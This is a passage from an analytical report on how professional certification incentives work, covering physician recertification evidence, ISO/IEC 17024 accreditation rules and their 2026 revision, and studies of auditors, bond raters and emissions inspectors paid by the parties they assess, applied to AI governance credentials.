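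The comparison is strong because the year doctors were certified, not their own choice, determined who had to recertify. Gray worked for ABIM, but the main finding is hardly favorable to it. The saving may be real, but a board trying to improve patients' health would have hoped for fewer hospital stays.

Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 who had lifetime ones, at four veterans' hospitals. The doctors treated about 68,000 patients in total. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of ten measures of care, such as control of blood pressure. With only 34 doctors in one group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

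Later work is more favourable to the exams but harder to interpret. In a 2018 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Gray and colleagues found that doctors who had kept up their certification for 20 years did somewhat better on routine checks. For example, 58% of their diabetic patients had blood sugar tests twice a year, compared with 54% for doctors who had let it lapse. McDonald, Duhigg and colleagues (2018) found that internists who did not pass the recertification exam on time were about twice as likely to be disciplined by a state medical board. Neither study assigned doctors to groups at random, and careful doctors may be more likely to keep their paperwork in order and pass.

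The most direct support for testing comes from Gray and colleagues (2021), who ranked internists by their answers to the diagnosis questions on the recertification exam. Among patients with new problems, those who saw a doctor in the top third had about three fewer deaths per 1,000 visits over the next 90 days than those who saw one in the bottom third. An exam can therefore identify doctors whose patients do better, even if requiring everyone to take it does little to improve the doctors. Holders of the AIGP and the AAIA renew with credits and no exam, so renewal would not distinguish stronger holders from weaker ones.

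Doctors pushed back, and in February 2015 ABIM suspended part of its renewal programme and admitted that it had got it wrong. In the same year, critics founded a rival board that renews certificates based on continuing education alone. Even certifying bodies with great power over certificate holders find it hard to keep testing them.

### The claim that renewal is an illegal tie

Four internists sued ABIM in 2018 on behalf of a proposed class that Courthouse News put at roughly 100,000. They argued that ABIM illegally tied renewal to the original certificate. Tying means selling one product only to buyers who also take another, and US antitrust law can forbid it when the seller has power over the first market and the products are really separate. ABIM listed doctors who did not enrol in renewal as "not certified". The renewal fee was $160 in 2019, plus a charge for the assessment.

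The trial court dismissed the case in September 2019, holding that the certificate and its maintenance were "part of a single product and do not occupy distinct markets", as quoted by ABIM (2019). This meant ABIM could not have tied one product to another. The doctors appealed, arguing that "economic reality" forced them to renew because they were unlikely to find work otherwise, as Competition Policy International's *Medical Board Wins Appeal of Antitrust Suit* reported. The Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal in February 2021, finding that the doctors had not plausibly alleged that ABIM forced them to buy maintenance, according to MLex's *American Board of Internal Medicine gets dismissal of antitrust claims affirmed* (2021).

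In October 2023, a court also dismissed a similar claim against the board for psychiatry and neurology but let the plaintiffs amend it (Shearman & Sterling, *ABPN Wins Dismissal Of Antitrust Challenge To Professional Certification Program*). People with AI governance credentials would have a weaker case than the doctors, since hardly any employers require those credentials.

The courts were deciding a question of competition law, so they did not need to ask whether renewal improved patient care. But their single-product reasoning suggests that any renewal should certify the same thing as the original certificate. ABIM could point to an exam in its renewal programme, but a body that renews certificates based on attendance is selling the same title on much weaker evidence than it first required.

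### The case for making people renew

Renewal is easier to justify in AI governance than in most fields. Someone who passed the AIGP in spring 2024 studied a syllabus that the IAPP has since reorganised and a version of the AI Act that the EU has since amended. With a lifetime certificate, that person would remain certified on the basis of rules that no longer apply.

A credit requirement also helps holders whose employers are reluctant to give them time to learn, because it is easier to ask a manager for two days at a conference when a credential depends on it. Keeping an exam current costs money every year, and a recurring fee spreads that cost across everyone who benefits from the credential's reputation instead of leaving new candidates to cover it all through exam fees.

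The IAPP's rules only partly help keep holders up to date. The IAPP and ISACA both ask for about 10 hours of continuing education a year, but neither requires any of those hours to cover recent changes. A holder could renew the AIGP at the end of 2026 without having studied the amended AI Act.

Since 2022, ABIM has offered doctors an alternative to a single long exam. They answer 30 questions each quarter, may look things up, and learn straight away whether they were right. Quarterly questions can keep up with changes in medicine in a way that an exam every ten years could not. The answers also give ABIM a regular record of what doctors know, which an attendance list cannot provide.

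## What ISO/IEC 17024 requires and what it leaves out

A certifying body can ask an accreditor to check whether the way it runs its exam meets ISO/IEC 17024. The standard requires the body to base the exam on a study of the job, treat candidates alike and control its conflicts of interest, including any created by selling courses and memberships. The body still decides how hard the exam should be, which is the decision that matters most to employers in the economic models.

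### How a certifying body becomes accredited

Suppose a certifying body has an accredited privacy credential and wants accreditation for a new AI governance credential. It applies to an accreditor, names the scheme and sends documents such as its job analysis, exam procedures and conflict-of-interest policy. The assessors read these and then look at how the body works in practice. PJLA (2026), an American accreditor, says its assessments against the newest edition of the standard may include staff interviews, statistical checks of the exam, a sample of certification records and a witnessed activity.

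An assessor can watch an exam session to see whether the supervisors check identities and keep phones out. To judge whether the questions suit the job, the assessor has to rely on the job analysis and the records of how experts wrote and reviewed the questions.

When assessors find that the body does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity, which the body has to correct. PJLA accredits the body to the new edition only after the body has closed every nonconformity and PJLA has made a positive decision. Surveillance assessments normally follow each year, with a fuller reassessment at longer intervals.

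Each yearly visit covers only a sample of records, so repeated visits are more likely to catch errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body wrongly passes 2% of candidates and an assessor checks 30 records a year. The chance that all 30 look correct is about 55% in one visit, but the chance of finding no errors over five visits is about 5%. Sampling therefore works well against persistent carelessness that shows up in the records, but it does not reveal whether an exam question tests the wrong skill.

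Accreditation covers the named scheme, not everything the body sells. The body in this example needs a further assessment, called an extension of scope, to add its AI credential. Its accredited privacy credential is still weak evidence in favour of the AI one, since the same managers probably handle appeals, security and conflicts of interest for both. But the accreditor has not examined the AI credential's job analysis, questions or pass mark. This matters to employers considering the IAPP's credentials, because its AIGP was not among the accredited ones in September 2026.

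### Discounts for members

Clause 4.3.6 of the current edition of ISO/IEC 17024 (ISO/IEC, 2026) forbids a certifying body from restricting certification through "undue financial or other limiting conditions", and gives membership of an association as an example.

The IAPP's prices for the AIGP would probably pass this test if the credential were accredited, because non-members can take the exam for $150 more than members pay. But the clause sets no limit on the difference. If non-members had to pay $5,000, the exam would still formally be open to everyone, but almost every candidate would join the IAPP. An assessor would then have to decide whether the price had become "undue".

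The IAPP's suspension of holders whose membership lapses mid-term is harder to judge. If they can restore the credential by paying the ordinary maintenance fee, membership is only one way to cover that fee. If they could restore it only by rejoining, the rule would make certification depend on membership, which the clause forbids.

Clause 4.3.7 is broader and forbids a certifying body to let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise its impartiality. If a board lowers the pass mark because course sales have been poor, and the minutes record that reason, an assessor has clear evidence of a breach. If the minutes instead record that a panel of experts reconsidered what a new practitioner needs to know, the assessor has almost no evidence, even if sales were the real reason.

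The definitions weaken the clause further. ISO/IEC define impartiality as objectivity in the body's activities, its process and its outcome, and fairness as equal opportunity for success, which even a very easy exam can give every candidate. An assessor could argue that a pass mark chosen to increase revenue is not objective, but would have to prove the motive. In a guidance annex to a draft, ISO/IEC (2025) named a certifying body's source of revenue as a possible threat to impartiality, but stated that the annex's principles were not requirements.

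### Selling a course with the exam

ISO/IEC 17024 treats an organisation's selling both training and certification as a threat to impartiality in itself. Clause 5.2.3 allows an organisation to offer both if it meets five conditions. The table applies these conditions to the AIGP, although the IAPP does not have to meet them for an unaccredited credential.

| Condition in clause 5.2.3 | How it would apply to the AIGP |
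|---|---|
| Document the threats and how the body removes or reduces them | The IAPP would need a written account of, for example, who can see exam questions |
| Show that certification is independent of training | Separate course and exam writers would count in the IAPP's favour |
| Give no impression that using both services brings an advantage | A discounted package could be a problem |
| Do not make the body's own course the only accepted route if an equivalent exists | The AIGP requires no course |
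| Do not let staff examine or supervise people they trained, unless the body can show how it controls the conflict | This matters little in a multiple-choice exam |

The last condition has little effect here because the standard defines an examiner as someone who scores an exam that needs judgement, and a computer can score multiple-choice answers. The people who write the questions are the ones who could favour course customers, and the second condition covers them.

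Clause 5.2.2 bars a certifying body from stating or implying that certification would be "simpler, easier or less expensive" with a particular course. The IAPP's 2026 conference prices are a good test case for this rule, because members paid $450 for the AIGP exam alone but $100 when they bought it in a package with the $1,545 course.

On a plain reading, an advertisement for that package implies that the exam is cheaper for people who take the course. The seller could answer that package buyers spend $1,195 more than people who buy the exam alone, so the course does not make certification cheaper overall, and an assessor might accept this. The seller could also keep the exam at $450 and discount the course to $1,195 for anyone who buys both. Every customer would pay the same total as before, but the advertisement would describe a cheaper course instead of a cheaper exam.

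The clause thus restricts how a body describes its prices more than what it charges. The ban on suggesting an advantage from using both services is harder to avoid, because the buyer still saves $350 whatever the seller calls the discount. To avoid the problem entirely, a body would have to charge everyone in the same membership category the same exam price and set a course price that does not depend on whether the buyer also purchases the exam.

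### From the job to the pass mark

The standard is strongest in its rules on what a scheme must contain. The previous edition (ISO/IEC, 2012) required certifying bodies to involve appropriate experts, conduct and update a job analysis, and match the assessment method to the competence the job needs.

A job analysis often includes a survey in which practitioners rate how often they do each task and how important it is. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 5, they rate looking up legal definitions 5 for frequency and 3 for importance, and spotting gaps in test data 2 for frequency and 5 for importance. If the certifying body multiplies the two ratings, the legal task gets 15 of the 25 total points, and so 60% of the questions. If it uses importance alone, the legal task gets about 38%. Both methods are defensible, and an assessor would mainly check that the body had a reason for its choice and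 followed it.

The result also depends on who answers the survey. An association that sends it to its own members, most of whom came from privacy, will probably find that AI governance consists largely of the work privacy staff do. The 2012 edition guarded against this by requiring a structure that fairly represents everyone significantly concerned, "without any interest predominating".

The requirement that an assessment match the competence it tests could be the most useful one for AI governance. ISO/IEC 17024 allows written, oral, practical and observational exams. If a job analysis found that reviewers must notice when groups are missing from test data, an assessor could use the matching requirement to ask the certifying body how a multiple-choice question that lists the omission shows that a candidate would notice it unaided. The standard does not define what counts as a good enough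 answer.

The pass mark must also follow from the scheme. Clause 9.3.1 of the 2012 edition requires different versions of an exam to be comparable in content and difficulty, and pass/fail decisions to be valid. The standard does not prescribe a method for setting the pass mark. Many certifying bodies use some form of the Angoff method, in which experts picture a candidate who is only just competent, estimate the chance of that person answering each question correctly, and add up the estimates to get the pass mark.

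Suppose an exam has 85 scored questions, and experts estimate, on average, that a just-competent candidate would answer 68% of them correctly. The pass mark is then 58. If the certifying body had described that candidate as a newcomer with a few weeks' study, the average estimate might have been 60% and the pass mark 51. If candidates score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 9, about 61% would pass at the higher mark and about 85% at the lower. In both cases the body used qualified experts, followed a recognised method and kept records. Most of the difference in strictness comes from how the certifying body describes the just-competent candidate.

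Reliability, the consistency of scores across times, places, versions of the exam and examiners, is easier to check. Statisticians often express it as a number from 0 to 1. If the exam above has a reliability of 0.85, a candidate's score typically varies by about 3.5 points between attempts by chance. Someone whose usual score is 54.5 would reach the pass mark of 58 about one time in six, and would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The 2012 edition sets no limit on retakes, so even a reliable exam will certify some persistent candidates who fall below its own standard.

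Reliability also doesn't show that an exam covers the right things. An exam on AI governance vocabulary could give very consistent scores and still leave most of the job untested.

### What holders must show at renewal

ISO/IEC 17024 has stricter renewal requirements than the practice of many certifying bodies would suggest. The 2012 edition requires recertification to confirm continued competence through an impartial assessment. It lists six methods, including an exam, structured interviews, on-site assessment and professional development, but a certifying body only has to "consider" them. Another listed method, confirmation of satisfactory work, is the closest the standard comes to a check on how holders perform.

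A renewal based on continuing education credits can therefore meet the standard. The 2025 draft added a note that activities supported only by the holder's own declaration do not count as an impartial assessment. The IAPP's monthly audits of outside activities would help it satisfy that condition, because they check declarations against paperwork.

Two other rules suit a fast-moving field. When a body decides how often holders must renew, it must consider changes in technology, the maturity of the field and the risks an incompetent person creates. If a change to the scheme calls for further assessment, the body must publish how it will check that existing holders meet the new requirements. If the AIGP had been accredited, the IAPP would have had to decide whether the amended AI Act was such a change. If it was, the IAPP could have checked holders at renewal, but it would have had to explain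 how.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

ISO and IEC published the third edition of the standard in March 2026, and certifying bodies have three years to move to it. According to IAS (2026), another American accreditor, Global ACI's arrangement will stop recognising accreditation to the 2012 edition after 27 March 2029. The change does not require existing holders to sit a new exam. PJLA lets certifying bodies move them to the new edition when they next renew.

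The most visible addition is clause 6.5, on the use of AI by certifying bodies. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), required a body that uses AI in any part of certification to monitor it continuously, have experts validate its output, keep it under human oversight, and show that its use is valid, reliable and fair. It also required that people who interact with the AI know about it and acknowledge it.

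These rules could make practical exams more affordable. An AI governance exam might ask candidates to review a system's documentation in writing, with a language model scoring the answers and experts checking a sample. Clause 6.5 would not forbid this, but the certifying body would need evidence that the model and the experts agree, including on answers that sound good but miss the main problem. Anastasopoulos's PJLA presentation on the final draft, *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, includes automatic scoring and question writing among its examples of AI in certification.

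Certifying bodies were unsure how to apply the rules. At ANAB's webinar *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, participants asked how to document human oversight, whether they could use commercial AI tools they had not trained, and whether a general mention of "AI" was enough disclosure.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17024 would have required a certifying body to publish the context and extent of its use of AI. The final draft dropped that duty but kept the duty to tell individuals who interact with the AI. Under the final draft, a body could use a model to write all its exam questions without telling employers, as long as it met the rules on validation and oversight.

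Clause 6.5 concerns the certifying body's use of AI. The exam security rules, which the final draft kept, cover candidates who hide phones. Under these rules, a body must supervise exams, prevent access to unauthorised aids and check results for signs of cheating. The published edition also allows AI to supervise exams if the other requirements are met.

A less visible change is the removal of a duty to involve interested parties in how a certifying body works. Clause 4.3.8 of the 2012 edition required "balanced involvement of interested parties", a group that can include employers, regulators and consumers as well as credential holders. The 2025 draft kept the duty but called it balanced participation. The final draft dropped it from clause 4.3, and the published edition has it in neither clause 4.3 nor clause 5.1, which covers the body's structure. The published text still requires a structure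 that safeguards impartiality, but these clauses no longer name the people who must take part.

The removal may be a side effect of one of the main changes ISO/IEC list, which aligns the standard with common wording that ISO uses for accreditors and certifying bodies of all kinds. It still matters for incentives because employers rely on the credential but often do not pay for it, and the old clause gave them a claim to be heard on matters such as budgets and course sales. They may keep a say in what exams cover, since the 2025 draft retained the rule against any interest predominating in the design of a scheme, and Anastasopoulos describes the core concepts of that part of the final draft as unchanged.

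The rules on training became stricter in one way and looser in another. They now cover courses sold by a related body, such as a sister company, so a certifying body can no longer avoid them by moving its courses into a separate company. A training partner might also count as a related body if its contract gives it an interest in who passes. The 2012 edition barred people from examining anyone they had trained in the previous two years, unless the certifying body showed that a shorter gap was safe. The new edition drops the fixed period and bars trainers from examining or supervising their own trainees unless the body can show how it controls the conflict of interest. Anastasopoulos calls this separation "evidence-based, not rule-based". The new rule is harder for an outsider to check than a fixed period, and it depends more on how demanding the assessor is.

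### What no clause demands

ISO/IEC 17024 sets no minimum exam difficulty, and a common level would make little sense for a standard that covers welders, fitness trainers and AI auditors. The requirements still rule out the extreme case in the earlier pass-mark example, where 99 of 100 candidates pass, because a certifying body would struggle to justify a pass mark that people with no preparation could reach. The body has a wide choice of difficulty between that extreme and a demanding exam.

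Accreditation does more to keep a standard stable than to make it high. A body that quietly made later versions of its exam easier would break the rule on comparable difficulty, and an assessor might notice at the next yearly visit. By the earlier reputation formula, the gain from laxity must be about six times as large to be profitable if the body is caught after one year rather than five. This protects the standard only if the assessor treats the change as a breach and the body loses something as a result. The protection is also much weaker when a body lowers its pass mark openly, after a new study that describes the just-competent candidate as less able.

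ISO/IEC 17024 also does not require certifying bodies to publish pass rates. The final draft's list of what they must make public includes the scope of the certification, entry requirements, renewal rules and a description of the assessment, but not pass rates. One reason to leave them out is that a high rate can mean either an easy exam or well-prepared candidates. But if the rate rose suddenly without a change in who applies, employers would have reason to ask why, and they cannot see the rise if the body does not publish the rate.

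The most important omission is a requirement for evidence that certified people do better work. The standard defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the scheme intends it to measure, and a careful match between the exam and the job analysis can satisfy that definition. Predictive validity, meaning that scores forecast performance at work, is a separate property and harder to demonstrate. Yet the standard defines the scope of a certification as the jobs or functions that a certified person "can perform competently". An employer could easily read that as a finding about performance, but it usually rests on expert judgement and exam scores.

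This omission is also understandable. The American studies of internists could compare exam scores with deaths because Medicare had records of the doctors' patients. AI governance has no comparable records, and a young certifying body could not produce evidence linking scores to outcomes in time to become accredited. Requiring it would probably leave most new fields without accredited credentials. A more realistic rule might require certifying bodies to report whether they have looked for such evidence and what they found.

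### The NCCA's alternative

American certifying bodies can also seek accreditation from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA), which is best known in health care and fitness. It accredits individual programmes under its own standards, which, like ISO/IEC 17024, require a job analysis, a documented study to set the pass mark, and evidence of reliability. They also address the separation of certification from education.

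The NCCA goes further on governance and openness. It expects a certification programme to control its own essential decisions, even within a larger association, and to have a voting public member on its governing body. Under this rule, the people responsible for the pass mark at the IAPP or ISACA could refuse a request from managers who wanted more credential holders, but those managers could still decide the programme's budget. The NCCA's standards have also called for a yearly public summary of certification activity, and many accredited programmes publish how many people took and passed their exams.

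Those figures would help an employer notice a change in an AI credential, but they would not show whether the exam was hard enough to begin with. The NCCA does not set a common level of difficulty either, and a job analysis and a pass-mark study do not prove that certificate holders do better work. ISO/IEC 17024 has the advantage of international recognition, which matters for a credential used by companies in several countries. A certifying body can hold both accreditations, and an employer comparing two AI credentials would learn more from the underlying reports than from which accreditor's mark each carries.

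### Who checks the accreditors

Certifying bodies pay the accreditors that assess them, so accreditors have a version of the incentive problem they are supposed to solve. In the United States, certifying bodies can choose between several accreditors, including ANAB, IAS and PJLA. They can also use a foreign accreditor. PECB, a Canadian company, obtained accreditation from the Korea Accreditation Board. A certifying body may have good reasons for its choice, such as price, language or speed, so the choice alone is not evidence that the accreditor is lenient.

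Accreditors already differ in ways that matter to their customers. IAS stopped taking new applications under the 2012 edition on 1 September 2026, while PJLA will take them until 31 December 2027. A new certifying body that found the AI rules burdensome could gain 16 months by choosing PJLA, although it would still have to meet the rules by the end of March 2029. A longer transition may simply be more convenient for small bodies, but accreditors can compete on convenience.

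Large customers are probably the hardest to refuse. PJLA sets the length of its transition assessments partly by how many schemes a body runs, how complex they are, and how many people it has certified. If fees follow the time spent, a large association pays more than a small company. Suppose an accreditor has 60 customers that pay $15,000 a year each and one association that pays $150,000. Losing the association would cut its income by about 14%, compared with about 1.4% for one of the smaller customers.

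Accreditors also sell training on the standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Workshop* costs $1,075, and both instructors served on the working group that wrote the revision. Another ANAB course, *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, is taught partly by an ANAB lead assessor and covers the evidence assessors will expect. Better-informed certifying bodies probably run better schemes, and few people know the text as well as its writers. But if a certifying body sold a course in which one of its examiners taught what examiners look for, ANAB would have to check it against clause 5.2.3. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, forbids accreditors from consulting for the bodies they assess but allows general training.

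Peer review is the main check on accreditors. To join the international arrangement that Global ACI now manages, an accreditor has to let a team from other accreditors examine its procedures and watch its assessors, and reviews continue after it joins. Recognition covers particular kinds of accreditation, so an accreditor recognized for testing laboratories is not automatically recognized for the certification of people. *Publication of the new international standards*, from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, points certifying bodies to the criteria for signing the association's own agreement.

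The reviewers have reason to be strict, because a lax accreditor lowers the value of every accreditor's mark and may take customers from stricter ones. But they also have reason to be lenient, because the accreditor under review may supply the reviewers for their own next evaluation. Accreditors also depend on employers' trust, but few hiring managers could name an accreditor, so any loss of reputation would mostly come through other accreditors and regulators.

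The EU reduces competition between accreditors. Regulation 765/2008 gives each member state a single national accreditation body, which must not seek a profit or compete with its counterparts. A certifying body normally has to use the one in its own country, which removes most of the opportunity to shop around but leaves a dissatisfied applicant with few alternatives. The national body still usually charges the organisations it assesses.

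Assessors and peer reviewers apply the existing standards, so if a certifying body sets a low pass mark by an acceptable method, its assessor has no breach to report and the reviewers who later observe the assessor have no error to find. Experiments with auditors in other industries give better evidence on the separate question of whether assessors overlook breaches of existing rules when the bodies they assess pay them.

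### "Accredited" and "aligned with"

A certifying body can design a credential to follow ISO/IEC 17024 without asking anyone to check it. Sellers describe such credentials as "aligned with", "built to" or "compliant with" the standard, phrases that are easy to mistake for claims of accreditation. The table lists typical wording and what an employer can infer from it.

| Typical wording | Who has checked the scheme | What the employer should ask |
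|---|---|---|
| "This certification is accredited under ISO/IEC 17024" | An accreditor, if the claim is true | Does the accreditor's directory list this scheme, and is the accreditation current? |
| "We are an accredited certification body" | An accreditor has checked at least one scheme, perhaps a different one | Does the accreditation cover this credential? |
| "Accreditation pending" | Nobody has reached a finding yet | When did the body apply, and for which scheme? |
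| "Aligned with ISO/IEC 17024" | Usually only the seller | Has anyone outside the company assessed it? |
| "Based on ISO/IEC 42001" | The phrase describes the subject of the exam | Who checks how the body runs the exam? |

Accredited bodies have more to lose from a misleading claim than sellers without accreditation, who face only general consumer law and customer complaints. The 2012 edition requires accredited bodies' advertising to be accurate, so an accreditor can treat a false claim as a nonconformity. Accreditors themselves rely on declarations for a time. ANAB required its accredited bodies to attest by 1 October 2026 that they had moved to the new edition, and PJLA will require a similar declaration by 31 March 2028. PJLA then checks the claim at the body's next assessment and can suspend or withdraw accreditation if the body cannot support it.

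"Aligned with" can still be an honest description. A new AI credential may have too few candidates to produce the statistics an accreditor wants, or its owner may not yet be able to afford the assessment. The owner can publish its job analysis, the method and result of its pass-mark study, its reliability figures and its pass rates. An employer with someone able to read those documents would learn more about the exam from them than from the accreditor's mark alone.

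## Evidence from markets where the examined party pays

Candidates pay certifying bodies, and certifying bodies pay accreditors. Researchers have measured the effects of similar arrangements in pollution auditing, bond rating and car emissions testing, and have studied how graders of sports cards compete. None of these studies looked at an exam for people, so they apply to AI governance credentials only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some parts of the credential business than for others.

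### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor that the plant chooses and pays. The safeguards look strict on paper. Members of an audit team need degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the state regulator recertifies each team every two years. A firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports.

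*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to new audit rules for two years. Under the new rules, they picked each plant's auditor at random, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'.

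The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The usual price of an audit was lower than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

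Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that hired them.

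The regulator had certified all of these auditors, and they evidently knew how to measure pollution, because they did it properly once the plant no longer chose and paid them. A certificate can likewise show that Ana, the auditor from the first section, knows how to audit an AI management system, but not that she would fail a client who might hire someone else next year.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed because they introduced all the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since without checks auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency would still win clients. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not vary its timing at random. Some false reporting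 continued under the new rules. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39% fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

Accreditors resemble these auditors more than anyone else in the credential business does, because the certifying bodies they assess choose and pay them. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, accreditors undergo peer review. They probably also have more of a reputation to protect, because Gujarat's regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. But peer reviewers only watch an assessor at work, rather than repeating the measurement as the colleges did.

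The comparison with an examiner is looser. In Gujarat, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, so a busy team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. A body that examines 10,000 people a year loses 0.01% of its candidates when one leaves, so no single candidate can press for a pass. Exam fees are also already flat, which was one of the reforms in Gujarat. The colleges there could check an auditor's reading by sampling the same chimney or outflow with the same equipment, typically ten days later, but no instrument gives a second reading of a person's judgement about AI risk.

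### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

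While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

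The comparison with Moody's rules out a general rise in bond quality, but it does not show which agency was right before 1974. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid it. The study does show that S&P's ratings shifted in favour of bond issuers once they became its customers, and that the shift was largest where S&P stood to earn the most.

Having investors pay does not guarantee neutrality either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the positions their paying clients held, although less so when a company had sophisticated investors who might notice. An employer that pays for its staff to take an AI governance exam could have a similar interest in the result, especially if it wants to tell clients that its whole team is certified.

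Charging investors also has a practical weakness, which may explain why the agencies stopped doing it. Investors could share a rating with others who had not paid, and the agencies changed who paid around the time cheap photocopying spread. The problem is worse for credentials. If a bank paid to have an applicant examined and then hired someone else, the applicant could show the result to every other bank for free. Candidates keep most of the benefit of a credential, so it is not surprising that they usually pay for it.

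The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends payment by issuers, arguing that it gives a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or governments. It notes that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage-based products at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, which they could do even if every grade was too generous. Rating scales have around twenty grades, so inflated ratings still preserve much of the order. An exam that reports only pass or fail has a single threshold, and lowering it makes people who met the old standard indistinguishable from those who meet only the new one.

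### What a third rating agency did to the other two

Moody's and S&P dominated bond rating until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers. Fitch issued less than a tenth of ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew by different amounts. In real estate, Fitch's average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s. In air, water and road transport and pipelines, its share rose only from 12% to 15%.

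Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the difference in bond yields and predicted defaults less accurately. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe in industries where Fitch had a small share, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was large.

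Financial ratios from company accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that the pattern did not arise because defaults there were harder to predict. Fitch's growth also did not follow an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Becker and Milbourn largely rule out companies shopping for a favourable rating, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the company pays. Their preferred explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could earn from a good reputation, as in Strausz's model of a certifier with a smaller market share.

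More competition does not always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite studies finding that a second agency's entry improved the rating of insurers and that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. They point out that analysts make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out who was right, whereas a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years. AI governance is closer to bonds in this respect, because employers are slow to learn how good a reviewer is.

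The bond-rating study is a poor guide to what will happen with AI governance credentials, because Moody's and S&P had decades of profitable business to protect, while none of these credentials is old enough to have a reputation that competition could erode. But certifying bodies also face a pressure from candidates that was mostly absent from the bond data. A candidate can avoid a hard exam by taking another one, whereas a company that issued bonds could not escape a harsh rating from Moody's.

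Inflated ratings would cause trouble even if investors could see through them, because laws and contracts refer to rating categories and change slowly. Job advertisements have the same weakness. A human resources department may copy its list of preferred credentials from one year's advertisement to the next, even after a certifying body has changed its pass mark.

### Car inspections in New York

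New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages and other stations between 2007 and 2010. It counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for the year, the neighbourhood, and the car's make, model, age and mileage.

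Each additional nearby rival was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. About 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to a little over one extra pass for every hundred failures. Bennett and colleagues estimate that about 39,000 more of the 28 million tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a nearby rival. They say they cannot prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open.

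Several details still suggest that the stations were competing on leniency. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles did not pass more cars when there were more stations nearby. Neither did stations testing luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch stations. The clearest evidence comes from a change in the test. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but the car must then be driven for a while to complete its self-checks. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two checks incomplete, but later cars with only one, which makes the trick much harder. One more rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones.

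That result is encouraging for multiple-choice exams. Competition had no measurable effect where the test left the inspector little room to manipulate it, and an exam scored by computer leaves a marker even less. But Pierce and Snyder's earlier paper, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when emissions limits were tightened, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits changed. Inspectors can apparently undo a stricter limit for individual cars, whereas a certifying body that raises its pass mark by one question will fail everyone who is now one question short.

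Inspection stations resemble certifying bodies more in how they earn money than in what they test. A test brought in $27, while a car owner's future repairs were worth far more, over $2,200 a year for one popular model. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. Failing a car could bring in immediate repair work, but the owner could also take the car elsewhere, so keeping a long-term customer was worth more. Certifying bodies that depend on renewals and conferences face a similar choice, because failing a candidate brings in a retake fee but may lose a long-term customer.

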